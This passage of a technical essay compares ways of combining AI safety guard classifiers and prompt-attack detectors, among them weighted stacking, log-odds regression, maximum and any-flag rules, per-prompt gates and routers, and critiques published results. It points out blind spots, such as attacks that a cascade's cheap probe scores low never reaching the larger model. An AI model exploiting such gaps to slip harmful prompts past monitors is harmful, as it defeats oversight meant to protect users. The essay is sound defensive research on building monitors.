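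The weights can be interpreted more precisely when the models are well separated, meaning that in nearly every case one of them gives the true outcome a far higher probability than all the others do. Under this assumption, Yao, Pirš and colleagues (2021) conclude in Theorem 1 of *Bayesian hierarchical stacking* that a model's weight is approximately the share of cases in which it is the best model. The exact size of its lead does not matter once the lead is wide. Strictly, the theorem is about scores. Weights set equal to these shares achieve nearly the best possible log score, and the shortfall shrinks as the leads grow and the exceptions become rarer.

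To illustrate the condition, suppose A is better on 70% of prompts and B on 30%. If the better classifier always gives the true label probability 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01, the best weight on A is 0.704. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the best weight is 0.75. With 0.6 and 0.4, it is 1, so B gets no weight even though it is better on 30% of prompts. The condition also fails for the four prompts in the table, since each classifier is better on two of them but A's weight is only 0.28.

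Yao and colleagues also prove that, under the same condition, stacking gives a model zero weight only if that model is rarely the best one. This is reassuring for an operator who wants to save money by dropping a zero-weight guard, but only when the guards are well separated, which two versions of Llama Guard probably are not.

In the running example 77% of the prompts are harmless, so a guard's share of wins mostly measures how often it is the best at recognising harmless prompts. A guard could therefore get most of the weight without being the best at catching harm. The operator can correct for this by giving harmful prompts more weight in the objective, but the combined scores will then need recalibrating.

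A better log score doesn't always mean better decisions. In the example with 0.99 and 0.01, stacking raises the mean log score from −1.39 for A alone to −0.61. The combined score is about 0.70 when only A scores the prompt as harmful, and about 0.30 when only B does. At a threshold of 0.5, the stack therefore repeats A's verdicts with less confidence and makes the same mistakes. A threshold below 0.30 flags whatever either classifier flags, and one above 0.70 flags only what both do. When classifiers' scores are this close to 0 or 1, fixed weights can produce very few different decision rules.

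### Adding log-odds instead

Logistic regression is the other common way to combine scores for yes-or-no labels, and it appears on the list of standard combiners in a university course, NTNU's *MA8701 Advanced methods in statistical inference and learning*. It adds up the log-odds $\ell_k$ of the scores:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\sum_k \beta_k \ell_k)}}.$$

The operator again chooses the coefficients that maximise the log score on held-out labels. With one classifier, this is Platt scaling. With several, the same fit calibrates and combines them in one step, and the coefficients do not have to add up to 1.

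That freedom is useful when the classifiers make independent errors. Say 23.1% of prompts are harmful, as in the running example, and two calibrated classifiers both give a prompt 0.4, well above the base rate. If their errors are independent within the harmful prompts and within the harmless ones, the right coefficients are 1 and 1 with an intercept of 1.20, and the combined probability is 0.60. A weighted average would stay at 0.4. But if one classifier is a copy of the other, 0.4 is correct, because the second score adds no information. Real guards fall between these two cases, and the regression uses the labels to estimate where.

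Log-odds also give more influence to scores near 0 or 1. The plain average of 0.001 and 0.8 is 0.40, but averaging their log-odds and converting back to a probability gives 0.06. So a guard that gives some attacks a score of 0.001 can do more damage here than in a weighted average of probabilities, unless its coefficient is small.

### Three rules without fitted weights

An operator with no labels to spare can average the scores. *Exploring the Use of Text Classification in the Legal Domain* (2017) uses this rule to classify legal documents because it is simple, stable and resilient to estimation errors. Averaging beats both classifiers in the four-prompt table. But it gives each near-copy of a classifier a full share of the weight, so with three versions of Llama Guard and one WildGuard, the Llama Guard family would get three quarters of the total. Stacking avoids this problem because it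 fits the family's total weight, and how the near-copies split that weight hardly matters.

Another option is to take the highest score, which suits classifiers that look for different things. *JurEE not Judges* (Nasrabadi, 2024) proposed a set of small classifiers for bank chatbots, each covering one kind of risk, such as attacks on the system or signs that a customer is vulnerable. If the classifier for system attacks gives a prompt 0.95 and four others each give it 0.02, the average is 0.21 and the maximum is 0.95. The maximum is the better summary because the low scores only mean that the prompt is not a complaint or a sign of distress.

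Taking the maximum can only raise a score, so it reduces missed harmful prompts at the risk of more false alarms. If the four prompts in the table are all harmful, the maximum has a mean log score of −0.198, far better than the stack, but if they are all harmless, its mean log score is −0.831, worse than either classifier.

Flagging a prompt if any classifier flags it is the same as thresholding the maximum score, except that each classifier can have its own threshold. Nasrabadi's classifiers have adjustable thresholds for each risk. Under this rule, recall is at least that of the best classifier, but the false positive rate is at least the highest individual rate and can be as high as the sum of all the rates. In the role-play and source-code example at the start, flagging whatever A or B flags leaves 7 misses and raises about 338 false alarms, if the errors are independent within each region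 and label. Each classifier alone had at least 40 misses but at most 216 false alarms.

A fair comparison between rules has to hold the false positive rate fixed, so each classifier needs a stricter threshold under the any-flag rule. With those thresholds, the any-flag rule tends to do better than averaging when one classifier detects a harm clearly and the others can't detect it, while averaging tends to do better when all of them detect it weakly.

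### Why the gains are often small

Combining can only correct errors that the classifiers do not share. If the errors in $K$ scores each have variance $\sigma^2$ and any two of them have correlation $\rho$, the error in the plain average has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\right).$$

Averaging five classifiers with a correlation of 0.8 removes only 16% of the variance, and adding more classifiers can never bring that above 20%. Averaging two with a correlation of 0.2 removes 40%. Correlation also weakens the any-flag rule. Two guards that each miss 20% of harmful prompts together miss 4% if their misses are independent, but 20% if they miss the same prompts. Guards often share training data, underlying models and definitions of harm, so some correlation is almost inevitable.

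A weighted average with non-negative weights that add up to 1 never exceeds the highest base score, so if every classifier scores an attack below 0.1, the combined score is also below 0.1. Logistic regression can exceed the highest score, as with the two scores of 0.4, but that doesn't help when both scores are far below the base rate. For example, two independent scores of 0.02 combine to about 0.001.

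Lowering the threshold works if harmless prompts score even lower, but often many of them do not. On a mixture of shifted test sets, every detector in *From Detection to Decision* caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. Under the any-flag rule, four detectors at the top of that range would catch only half the attacks even if no two of them caught the same one, with a false positive rate of up to 4%. The mixture was deliberately hard and 88% of it was attacks, so these are not rates to expect in ordinary traffic. Still, fixed weights cannot make up for scores that do not separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

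### Stacking against the best single classifier

Researchers disagreed early on about whether stacking beats choosing the best single model. In Ting and Witten's experiments, stacking won on nine of ten datasets, but the difference was statistically significant only on the four largest, which had about 3,000 to 20,000 examples. When they used a decision tree to combine the models instead, stacking did worse than the best single model on seven of the ten datasets, so making the combiner more flexible hurt performance overall.

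In *Is Combining Classifiers Better than Selecting the Best One*, Dzeroski and Zenko (2002) compared the leading stacking methods of the time with choosing the best single classifier by cross-validation, and found them comparable at best. Their 2004 journal article, *Is Combining Classifiers with Stacking Better than Selecting the Best One?*, reported the same result. However, a combiner built from model trees, which divide the cases into groups and fit a separate linear formula in each, clearly beat selection in the 2002 experiments. None of this work involved language models or attackers, but it is a good reason to include the best single guard in any comparison.

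A recent test on prompt attacks was similarly discouraging. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026), from the Singapore government's technology agency, GovTech, used 770 harmless prompts from public-service chatbots and 159 attacks generated with an automated tool. Five general-purpose language models judged each prompt, and each verdict became one of six scores between 0 and 1. Le and colleagues tried every combination of two, three or four judges. For each combination, they searched a grid of weights and thresholds for the highest F1 on four fifths of the data and tested the best setting on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every fifth had served as the test set.

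| Judges combined | Combinations tried | Better than their best smaller subset | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5 | | 0.880 |
| Two | 10 | 4 | 0.896 |
| Three | 10 | 2 | 0.901 |
| Four | 5 | 0 | 0.899 |

Le and colleagues attribute the losses to conflicting signals between models, but overfitting seems at least as likely. If the grid allows zero weights, four judges can reproduce any combination of three, so adding a judge can never lower F1 on the data used for fitting. Adding a judge can lower F1 on the test data only when the search has picked weights that suited the fitting data by chance. Each fit used only about 127 attacks, and F1 jumps when a single prompt crosses the threshold, so maximising F1 is more likely to overfit than maximising the log score.

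The best result also needs discounting, because the rise from 0.880 to 0.901 amounts to roughly half a dozen fewer errors in 929 prompts and comes from the best of 25 combinations, picked after seeing the test results. Le and colleagues also suggest that a weak judge can help by contributing something new, because adding Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite to the best pair raised F1 by 0.0025, but that is less than the gain from one fewer error. GovTech runs a single judge in production.

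Anthropic had more success combining two classifiers that work in different ways. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) combined a language model trained as a classifier with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it protects. They tested the pair on about 7,000 exchanges in which hired attackers had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set every system's threshold to refuse 0.1% of a standard set of ordinary conversations. A weighted average of the two classifiers' log-odds let through substantially fewer attacks than either classifier alone. Combining two trained language models, one about a third the size of the other, helped only modestly.

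The correlations fit this pattern. On the attack exchanges, the rank correlation between the probe's scores and the language model's was lower than that between the two language models' scores, even though all three were trained on the same kind of data. GovTech's judges were all given the same text and instructions, which may be part of why each added less information to the others.

Cunningham and colleagues chose each pair's weight on the test set, which would normally inflate the result. The effect is probably small here, because equal weights did nearly as well as the best ones for the probe and the language model. So most of the benefit came from choosing two classifiers with different errors, and an operator could get that benefit without fitting any weights.

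The production system weights the probe's score at 0.55 and the language model's at 0.45, but only on the roughly 5.5% of traffic where the probe's score is high enough to run the language model. For all other traffic, it uses only the probe's score. This saves a lot of computation, but an attack that gets a low score from the probe never reaches the language model.

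## Letting the weights change with the prompt

In the example at the start, no fixed weights could separate a villain's harmless speech from a harmful request for code, but a gate, which sets the weights for each prompt, could. The four common kinds of gate are a linear formula in a few features, a softmax function of an embedding, a tally of which classifiers were right on similar labelled prompts, and a router that runs only one or a few of the classifiers.

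An operator should adopt one of these methods only if it beats simpler options. *Dynamic selection of classifiers* (Britto, Sabourin and Oliveira, 2014), a review of methods that choose classifiers case by case, suggests that such a method should at least beat the best single classifier, the combination of all the classifiers and any fixed selection from the same pool. Stacking with prompt-dependent weights should also beat stacking with learned fixed weights. If a gate beats only a plain average, its whole advantage may come from using the labels rather than from varying the weights.

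### A formula in a few features

Sill, Takacs and colleagues (2009), in *Feature-Weighted Linear Stacking*, make each weight a linear function of $M$ features of the input:

$$w_k(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{M} v_{kj}\,f_j(x).$$

One feature is normally the constant 1, which gives each classifier a base weight that the other features adjust. Let $f_1 = 1$, and let $f_2$ be 1 for source code and 0 for role-play. Then $w_A = 0.9 - 0.8f_2$ and $w_B = 0.1 + 0.8f_2$ are the weights that classified both the speech and the code request correctly in the opening example.

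Putting this formula into the weighted sum of scores gives

$$s(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{M} v_{kj}\,f_j(x)\,s_k(x),$$

which is linear in the unknown coefficients $v_{kj}$. The operator can therefore multiply every score by every feature and run one ordinary regression on the $KM$ products. With $y_i = 1$ for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one, the coefficients minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(\sum_{k,j} v_{kj}\,f_j(x_i)\,s_k(x_i)-y_i\Bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_{k,j}v_{kj}^2.$$

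The last term is a ridge penalty, which discourages large coefficients. (The paper's formula has the sum over $k$ and $j$ outside the square, but the regression solved later in the paper has it inside.) For yes-or-no labels, the operator can instead multiply the features by the classifiers' log-odds and fit a logistic regression, which returns a probability. The weights don't have to be positive or add up to 1 in either version.

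Adding the features to the regression as separate inputs would leave the weights of A and B the same for every prompt. A separate input for source code, for example, would only raise or lower the combined score of every code prompt by the same amount.

Sill and colleagues used the method in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict customers' star ratings of films. They combined 119 models with 24 features and a constant, and fitted the resulting 2,975 coefficients to about 1.4 million ratings. Letting the weights vary lowered the error on the test set from 0.8634 to 0.8614, or about 0.2%. The first three features they added, including the number of ratings a film already had, account for more than half of that gain. A few later features made the test error slightly worse, though each had helped on the data used to choose them.

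They also tried the 24 features as separate inputs and report a gain of 0.0001, compared with 0.0024 from varying the weights on the same data. But the error they list for the separate inputs is 0.0012 below that of fixed weights, so one of the two figures must be wrong. Varying the weights helped more in either case.

In the running example, four features (the constant, role-play, source code and the low-resource language) and five classifiers would give 20 coefficients. Without a penalty, this amounts to fitting a separate regression in each region, and the five weights for the low-resource language would be estimated from its 60 prompts, 12 of them harmful. Penalising only the 15 coefficients for the three named regions pulls those regions' weights towards the ones for everyday chat. Sill and colleagues had about 470 ratings per coefficient, while this operator has 100 prompts per coefficient,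 only 23 of them harmful.

### A softmax gate on an embedding

The operator can avoid choosing features by hand and use a text embedding $h(x)$, a list of $d$ numbers. The gate has one list of $d$ coefficients, $\theta_k$, for each classifier, and turns them into weights with a softmax:

$$w_k(x)=\frac{e^{\theta_k\cdot h(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{\theta_j\cdot h(x)}}.$$

If every coefficient is zero, every classifier gets the same weight, so training can start from the plain average.

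The objective can be the same log score as for fixed weights, with $w_k(x_i)$ in place of $w_k$. Gradient ascent then takes one labelled prompt at a time and changes the coefficients by

$$\theta_k \leftarrow \theta_k+\eta\,\bigl(r_{k,i}-w_k(x_i)\bigr)\,h(x_i),\qquad r_{k,i}=\frac{w_k(x_i)\,p_{k,i}}{\sum_j w_j(x_i)\,p_{j,i}},$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size and $p_{k,i}$ is again the probability that classifier $k$ gave to the true label. Take the villain's speech, which A scored 0.10 and B scored 0.80. The speech is harmless, so A gave the true label a probability of 0.90 and B gave it 0.20. Starting from equal weights, $r_A$ is 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. That is higher than A's current weight of 0.5, so the step increases A's weight on this speech and on texts with similar embeddings. Unlike the objective for fixed weights, this one can have several peaks, and different starting points may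 lead to different gates.

The idea comes from the mixture of experts. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) trained several small networks so that each learned to handle part of the data, and showed that the procedure split a vowel-recognition task into parts that very simple networks could solve. Their networks could specialise during training, but stacking leaves the base classifiers unchanged, so the gate can only use differences that already exist between them.

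Small embedding models commonly produce embeddings of 384 numbers. A gate for five classifiers on such an embedding has 1,920 coefficients, nearly one for each of the 2,000 labels in the running example. One safeguard against overfitting is to give each classifier an additional constant and penalise only the embedding coefficients. A strong penalty then reduces the gate to learned fixed weights.

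### Accuracy among the nearest labelled prompts

A third kind of gate has no coefficients to fit. Woods, Kegelmeyer and Bowyer (1997), in *Combination of multiple classifiers using local accuracy estimates*, judge each classifier by how well it did on labelled examples close to the new one. In its simplest version, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run every classifier on the new prompt. If they all agree, return their verdict.
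2. Otherwise, find the nearest labelled prompts, for example the ten with the closest embeddings.
3. Compute the share of those ten that each classifier got right.
4. Use the verdict of the classifier with the highest share.

A variant, local class accuracy, counts only the neighbours that the classifier gave the same verdict as the new prompt. If a guard flags the new prompt, its local class accuracy is the fraction of the neighbours it flagged that were harmful.

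Ko, Sabourin and Britto (2008) noted that earlier methods of this type had done no better than a fixed selection of classifiers. They proposed rules that keep several classifiers and combine their votes, and found that these rules beat a fixed selection. One rule keeps only the classifiers that got every neighbour right. If there are none, the whole pool votes, according to *The choice of scaling technique matters for classification performance* (2022). A more lenient rule, described in *META-DES* (2018), keeps any classifier that got at least one neighbour right and measures its competence by the number it got right. In *Local Classifier Weighting by Quadratic Programming*, Cevikalp and Polikar use local accuracies to weight the classifiers' outputs, which is closer to stacking.

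Accuracy is a poor measure for safety classifiers because most neighbours are usually harmless. Suppose two of the ten neighbours are harmful. Guard C passes all ten, so its local accuracy is 80%. Guard D catches both harmful prompts but also flags three harmless ones, so its local accuracy is 70%. The procedure would choose C, which missed both harmful prompts. Local class accuracy wouldn't help if D flags the new prompt and C passes it, because only two of D's five flags were correct (40%), while eight of the ten prompts that C passed were harmless (80%). Averaging each guard's accuracy on harmful and harmless neighbours favours D, by 81% to 50%, but D's recall is estimated from only two prompts.

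The results also depend on how nearness is defined, which *On Meta-Learning for Dynamic Ensemble Selection* (2018) identifies as the main drawback of the approach. Embeddings group texts largely by topic, so a question about businesses that misused donations may be close to a request for help setting up a fake charity, even though a guard could be much less accurate on one than on the other.

Another difficulty is that the neighbours already have labels, so they could vote on the new case directly. *Dynamic Ensemble Selection VS K-NN* (2018) asks why anyone should use them to choose a classifier instead. The same question applies to any gate fitted to labelled text, and it matters a great deal for the safety detector results below.

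### Routing

The simplest router is a table that lists the best classifier for each region. The operator fills it in by comparing the classifiers in each region, then looks up the region of each new prompt. A learned router replaces the table with a model that predicts the best classifier from features of the prompt. To train it, the operator labels each held-out prompt with the classifier that did best on it.

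For five classifiers and the running example's four regions, the methods need the following:

| Method | What the operator fits | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights that add up to 1 | $K-1$ weights | 4 |
| Feature-weighted stacking | $KM$ coefficients | 20 |
| Softmax gate, 384-number embedding | $Kd$ coefficients | 1,920 |
| Nearest labelled prompts | the number of neighbours | 1 |
| Routing table | one choice per region | 4 |
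| Learned linear router, same embedding | $Kd$ coefficients | 1,920 |

The count for nearest neighbours understates the method's complexity, because the method makes a new estimate for every prompt, each from only ten or so labels.

A router runs only some of the classifiers, so it can be worth using even if it makes slightly more mistakes than the full combination. A study of routing therefore has to separate savings in computation from gains in accuracy.

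### AID's eight detectors

The most direct test of a softmax gate on safety detectors is *AID* (Adaptive Integration of Detectors) by Wang, Diao and colleagues (2025). *AID* used Wikipedia comments and tweets rather than chatbot prompts. Human raters had labeled the comments using six categories (toxic, severely toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate) and the tweets using two (hate speech and offensive).

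For each of the eight labels, Wang and colleagues trained a detector only on texts with that label. The detectors are variational autoencoders, networks that learn what their training texts have in common and measure how well a new text fits. Unusually for safety classifiers, they are trained without any harmless text, so they can't learn what distinguishes harmful text from ordinary text.

The gate uses a sentence embedding and the softmax formula above. Wang and colleagues wanted a high AUC, which gradient methods can't maximise directly. A common substitute compares every harmful text with every harmless one, but it is slow. They chose a cheaper loss:

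$$L=(m_0+d_0)-(m_1-d_1).$$

Here $m_0$ and $d_0$ are the mean and standard deviation of the combined scores of harmless texts, and $m_1$ and $d_1$ are those of harmful texts. Minimising $L$ moves the two groups of scores apart and narrows each group. This ranks the texts well, but the scores would still need calibrating.

Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for varying the weights. Suppose that each text is a single number $x$, that harmless texts lie around 0, and that one kind of harmful text lies around −4 and another around 6. Each detector's score is the log of how much more likely the text is under its own kind of harm than among harmless texts. With equal weights, the combined score is $x - 13$, so harmful texts around −4 score about −17, lower than harmless texts at about −13. No other fixed weights would catch both kinds, because the combined score is always a straight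 line in $x$ and can't be higher at both −4 and 6 than at 0. A gate can catch both by giving most of the weight to the first detector when $x$ is negative and to the second when $x$ is positive.

The example is a convincing argument against fixed weights, but it doesn't show that a gate is necessary. Taking the higher of the two detectors' scores needs no labels and also works, giving scores of 8 at −4, −8 at 0 and 18 at 6.

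In the experiments, the gate was trained on 2,000 texts and tested on 10,000. One task was to find texts that were toxic or offensive, with half of the harmful texts from each group. The gate reached an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.71 for the plain average of the eight detectors and 0.77 for the best of them. It needed few labels:

| Training texts | 200 | 600 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
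| AUC, toxic or offensive | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The advantage nearly vanishes with better detectors. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight ordinary classifiers trained on both harmful and harmless text, and with three public classifiers whose training data did not overlap with theirs:

| AUC | Gate | Average | Maximum | Best single |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight autoencoders, toxic or offensive | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
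| Eight ordinary classifiers, toxic or offensive | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Three public classifiers, hate speech | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Three public classifiers, offensive | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The gate beat the plain average by 0.01 on both tasks with the public classifiers, but was 0.01 behind with the eight ordinary classifiers. Wang and colleagues also tested these eight on each label separately. The gate beat the classifier trained for that label once, by 0.01, tied five times, and lost on hate speech and offensive tweets. The larger loss was on offensive tweets, where the gate had an AUC of 0.91 and the classifier had 0.95.

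These results can't establish a gain of 0.01 in AUC, because the gate's AUC on toxic or offensive text varied by 0.04 without a clear pattern as Wang and colleagues added the autoencoders one at a time. It was 0.95 with three autoencoders, 0.91 with four, 0.95 with six and 0.92 with all eight.

The plain average is also sometimes an unfairly weak baseline. In one test, Wang and colleagues paired an ordinary classifier for toxic text, which had an AUC of 0.89 alone, with the autoencoder for offensive text, which had 0.62. The average of the two also had an AUC of 0.62, probably because the autoencoder's scores vary over a much wider range and so almost entirely determine the average. The gate reached 0.90, but averaging the scores after putting them on the same scale might have worked about as well.

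### When the gate does the classifying

AID's comparisons leave out learned fixed weights, so they can't show how much of the gain comes from varying the weights. They also leave out a classifier that uses only the embedding. The second omission may be more serious, because a gate that reads the text can become a classifier itself.

Suppose detector A gives every text a score of 0.9 and detector B gives every text 0.1. Both are useless. The combined score is

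$$s(x)=0.9\,w_A(x)+0.1\,\bigl(1-w_A(x)\bigr)=0.1+0.8\,w_A(x),$$

and with two detectors the softmax formula gives

$$w_A(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)\cdot h(x)}}.$$

This has the form of a logistic regression on the embedding. The gate can learn to give A more weight on texts that look harmful and B more weight on texts that look harmless. The combination may then classify texts very well, even though the gate has learned nothing about when A or B is reliable.

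I suspect this happened in much of AID. On the toxic-or-offensive task, the autoencoders for toxic and severely toxic text had AUCs of 0.70 and 0.77, and the gate reached 0.90 with only those two. The autoencoders for offensive text and hate speech had AUCs of 0.62 and 0.66, and the gate reached 0.88 with only those. The embedding seems likely to have supplied most of the information, although two weak detectors could in principle complement each other that well. This would explain the good result from 200 labels, since a few hundred examples are often enough to train a simple classifier on embeddings to recognise abusive language. It would also explain the lack of a gain with ordinary classifiers, which had already learned to tell harmful text from harmless. This is an inference from the published results, and training a classifier on the embedding alone would test it.

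Coscrato, Inácio and Izbicki (2019), in *The NN-Stacking*, ran both of the missing comparisons, though on problems of predicting a quantity. They used a neural network as the gate and compared it with fixed weights and with a network that predicted the answer directly from the inputs. The gate in this table is the version whose weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, as in AID:

| Mean squared error (lower is better) | Examples | Fixed weights | Gate | Direct network |
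|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU program performance | 241,600 | 30,829 | 18,749 | 14,596 |
| Release year of songs | 515,345 | 87.7 | 83.0 | 1,596 |
| Blog feedback | 60,021 | 594 | 541 | 677 |
| Superconductivity | 21,263 | 99.8 | 98.6 | 275 |

On the GPU data, the gate did far better than fixed weights, but the direct network, which uses no base models, did better still, so much of the gate's gain may have come from learning the task itself. A version of the gate with unrestricted weights beat the direct network, with an error of 11,336. On the song data, the direct network was wrong by 30 years on average, so it had clearly failed to train and is a poor comparison. On the two smaller datasets, the gate's lead over fixed weights is within the margin of error. Coscrato and colleagues conclude that varying the weights helps mainly on large datasets, and 2,000 labelled prompts would be a very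 small dataset by their standards.

To check whether a gate has learned where each guard is reliable, an operator can train a simple classifier on the embedding and add it to the fixed-weight stack as one more base classifier, using out-of-fold scores. If the gate does no better than this stack, there is little reason to think it has. The extra classifier may still be useful, but the operator should then test it as a new classifier that was trained on 2,000 examples and may miss any harm they don't cover.

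Calibrating the base scores first also limits the problem. Two useless classifiers would then both give every prompt the base rate, so the weights would not affect the combined score. With real guards, the weights can still change the combined score wherever the guards' scores differ.

### BAGEL: routing by surface features

*Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (Hassan, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes BAGEL, which routes prompts among nine small classifiers. Hassan and colleagues made each classifier by training a copy of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 on a different dataset of malicious and harmless prompts. The nine datasets contain 839,140 prompts in total. Hassan and colleagues used 70% of each dataset for training, 10% for fitting the router and the threshold, and 20% for testing.

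The router is a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. It uses nine surface features of the prompt:

- its length, its average word length and the randomness of its characters
- the proportions of spaces, special characters, digits and capital letters
- the numbers of common programming words and common English words

It uses these to predict which dataset the prompt came from, and is right 80.6% of the time. BAGEL then runs the classifier trained on that dataset and some other classifiers picked at random, averages their scores, and compares the average with a threshold.

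With five classifiers (one routed and four random), BAGEL missed 9.6% of attacks and flagged 6.7% of harmless prompts. With all nine, it missed 8.0% and flagged 5.1%. The router makes no difference when all nine run, because the score is a plain average of every classifier, so the lowest error rates come from the version without routing. Routing reduces computation by about 45% but raises each error rate by 1.6 percentage points.

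Hassan and colleagues stress that with five classifiers, BAGEL does almost as well as a version that always includes the right specialist. This is less impressive than it sounds, because BAGEL already includes the right specialist about 90% of the time. Even when the router is wrong, the four random picks have a 50% chance of including it. Picking all five at random would include it 56% of the time. The right specialist also has only a fifth of the weight when it is included.

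Using the right specialist alone is not the best choice either. With nine datasets, it raised few false alarms but missed a very large share of attacks. The ninth dataset probably explains much of this, since it supplies 55% of all the prompts. Before Hassan and colleagues added it, the routed classifier alone performed close to the best for most numbers of datasets. The shared threshold may also contribute, because a threshold chosen for averages may not suit a single classifier.

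One concern for anyone copying the design is that the router predicts which dataset a prompt came from, not which classifier will judge it correctly, and live traffic doesn't come from any of the nine datasets. Fomin's simple model also recognised datasets very well, but its verdicts on new ones were still unreliable. BAGEL scored an F1 of 0.922, compared with 0.534 for ShieldGemma and 0.208 for OpenAI's moderation service, but its test prompts came from the same sources as its training data, an advantage the other systems presumably did not have. A single copy of Prompt Guard 2 trained on all nine datasets would have been a more informative comparison, but the only single copy tested had no additional training.

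### SafeRoute: when to run the larger guard

*SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a more suitable target. It trains a router to decide when to use a larger guard, Llama Guard 3 8B, instead of a small one, Llama Guard 3 1B. It labels each training example 1 if the small guard is wrong and the large one is right, and 0 otherwise. Examples that both guards get wrong are labelled 0 because running the large guard wouldn't correct the error.

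Lee and colleagues first worked out what a perfect router could achieve on the WildGuardMix test set:

| | F1 | Share of texts sent to the large guard |
|---|---|---|
| Small guard | 0.670 | 0% |
| Large guard | 0.705 | 100% |
| Perfect router | 0.810 | 5.1% |

The perfect router, or oracle, beats the large guard because it uses the small guard's verdict when only the small guard is right. But it uses the true labels to choose, so some of its advantage may be impossible for any real router to achieve. Suppose two guards are each right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent and can't be predicted from the text. An oracle would be right 96% of the time, because both guards fail on only 4% of texts. A real router would still be right 80% of the time, because it would have no way to work out which guard to trust. A high oracle score shows that the guards make different errors, but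 a real router also needs features that predict those errors.

SafeRoute's features are the internal representation from which the small guard produces its verdict. A three-layer neural network uses them to estimate the probability that the label is 1, and the large guard runs if this probability exceeds a threshold. Since few examples have the label 1, Lee and colleagues balanced the two labels during training and used a language model to add seven paraphrases of each example.

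They trained the router on WildGuardMix and tested it on six benchmarks. The figures below are F1 scores for finding the texts that need the large guard, and the alternative is to use the large guard whenever the small one is uncertain:

| Routing F1 | SafeRoute | Small guard's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix, prompts | 0.505 | 0.311 |
| WildGuardMix, prompts and replies | 0.543 | 0.295 |
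| ToxicChat | 0.568 | 0.400 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 0.350 | 0.417 |
| XSTest | 0.499 | 0.247 |
| HarmBench | 0.512 | 0.409 |

The router had no training data from the last four benchmarks. It averages 0.48 on them, only slightly below its 0.52 on the two from WildGuardMix, so it generalizes fairly well. OpenAI's set is the exception, even when Lee and colleagues used IBM's Granite guard as the large model. The router also seems to have found a real pattern in HarmBench's jailbreaks, since, like the oracle, it used the large guard most often for attacks that rely on persuasion.

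The comparison with uncertainty is probably too favourable to SafeRoute. Lee and colleagues measured uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when the small guard's score is 0.5, and ran the large guard whenever entropy exceeded 0.5. When they applied temperature scaling to the small guard's scores first, the average routing F1 fell from 0.35 to 0.17. Temperature scaling does not change how the texts rank by uncertainty, so the whole drop must come from a badly placed cutoff. A better cutoff might have raised the original 0.35 as well.

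SafeRoute's final verdicts are better than the small guard's and about as good as the large one's, and it takes less time than running the large guard on every text. Its accuracy is still well below the oracle's. Lee and colleagues prove an upper bound on the remaining gap in average loss, and this bound is proportional to $\sqrt{P(\text{wrong route})}$. The bound is not very informative when so few texts need the large guard. A router that never used the large guard would be wrong on only 5.1% of texts in WildGuardMix, but the square root of 0.051 is 0.23. Halving the share of wrong routes would only lower the square root to 0.16.

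The choice of features mattered more. When Lee and colleagues replaced the small guard's internal representation with an embedding from ModernBERT, a separate language model, the router overfitted severely. They think the separate model fails to capture what the small guard is unsure about. Features from the large guard improved accuracy, but computing them made the system slower than running the large guard on every text. An operator building a gate should therefore try the guards' own features, where available, before relying on a general-purpose embedding like AID's.

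## How much a region's few labels can show

In the running example, weights for the low-resource language would rest on 60 labelled prompts, 12 of them harmful. Suppose A catches nine of the 12 and B catches six:

| Harmful prompts | B catches | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| A catches | 5 | 4 |
| A misses | 1 | 2 |

In this language, A's measured recall is 75% and B's is 50%. Two equally good classifiers often differ by this much on 12 prompts, so an operator who gives A most of the weight might be responding to chance.

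### Intervals and a paired test

The textbook 95% interval for a proportion $\hat p$ measured on $n$ cases is $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, which assumes that $n$ is large. If A had caught all 12 prompts, the interval would run from 100% to 100%, as if there were no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and found that these intervals are too narrow. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

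They recommend the Wilson interval instead:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

This gives 0.47 to 0.91 for A's recall, 0.25 to 0.75 for B's, and 0.76 to 1 for a classifier that caught all 12. They also recommend a Bayesian interval that treats every recall as equally likely before seeing the labels. For A, it runs from 0.46 to 0.91, so the choice of method matters far less than having more labels.

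The overlap between A's and B's intervals doesn't settle which is better, because both classifiers judged the same prompts. McNemar's test uses this pairing. It ignores the seven prompts that both caught or both missed and looks at the other five, where A won four times and B once. If the classifiers were equally good, each of those five would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 4 to 1, in either direction, is

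$$p = 2\times\frac{1+5}{2^5}=0.375.$$

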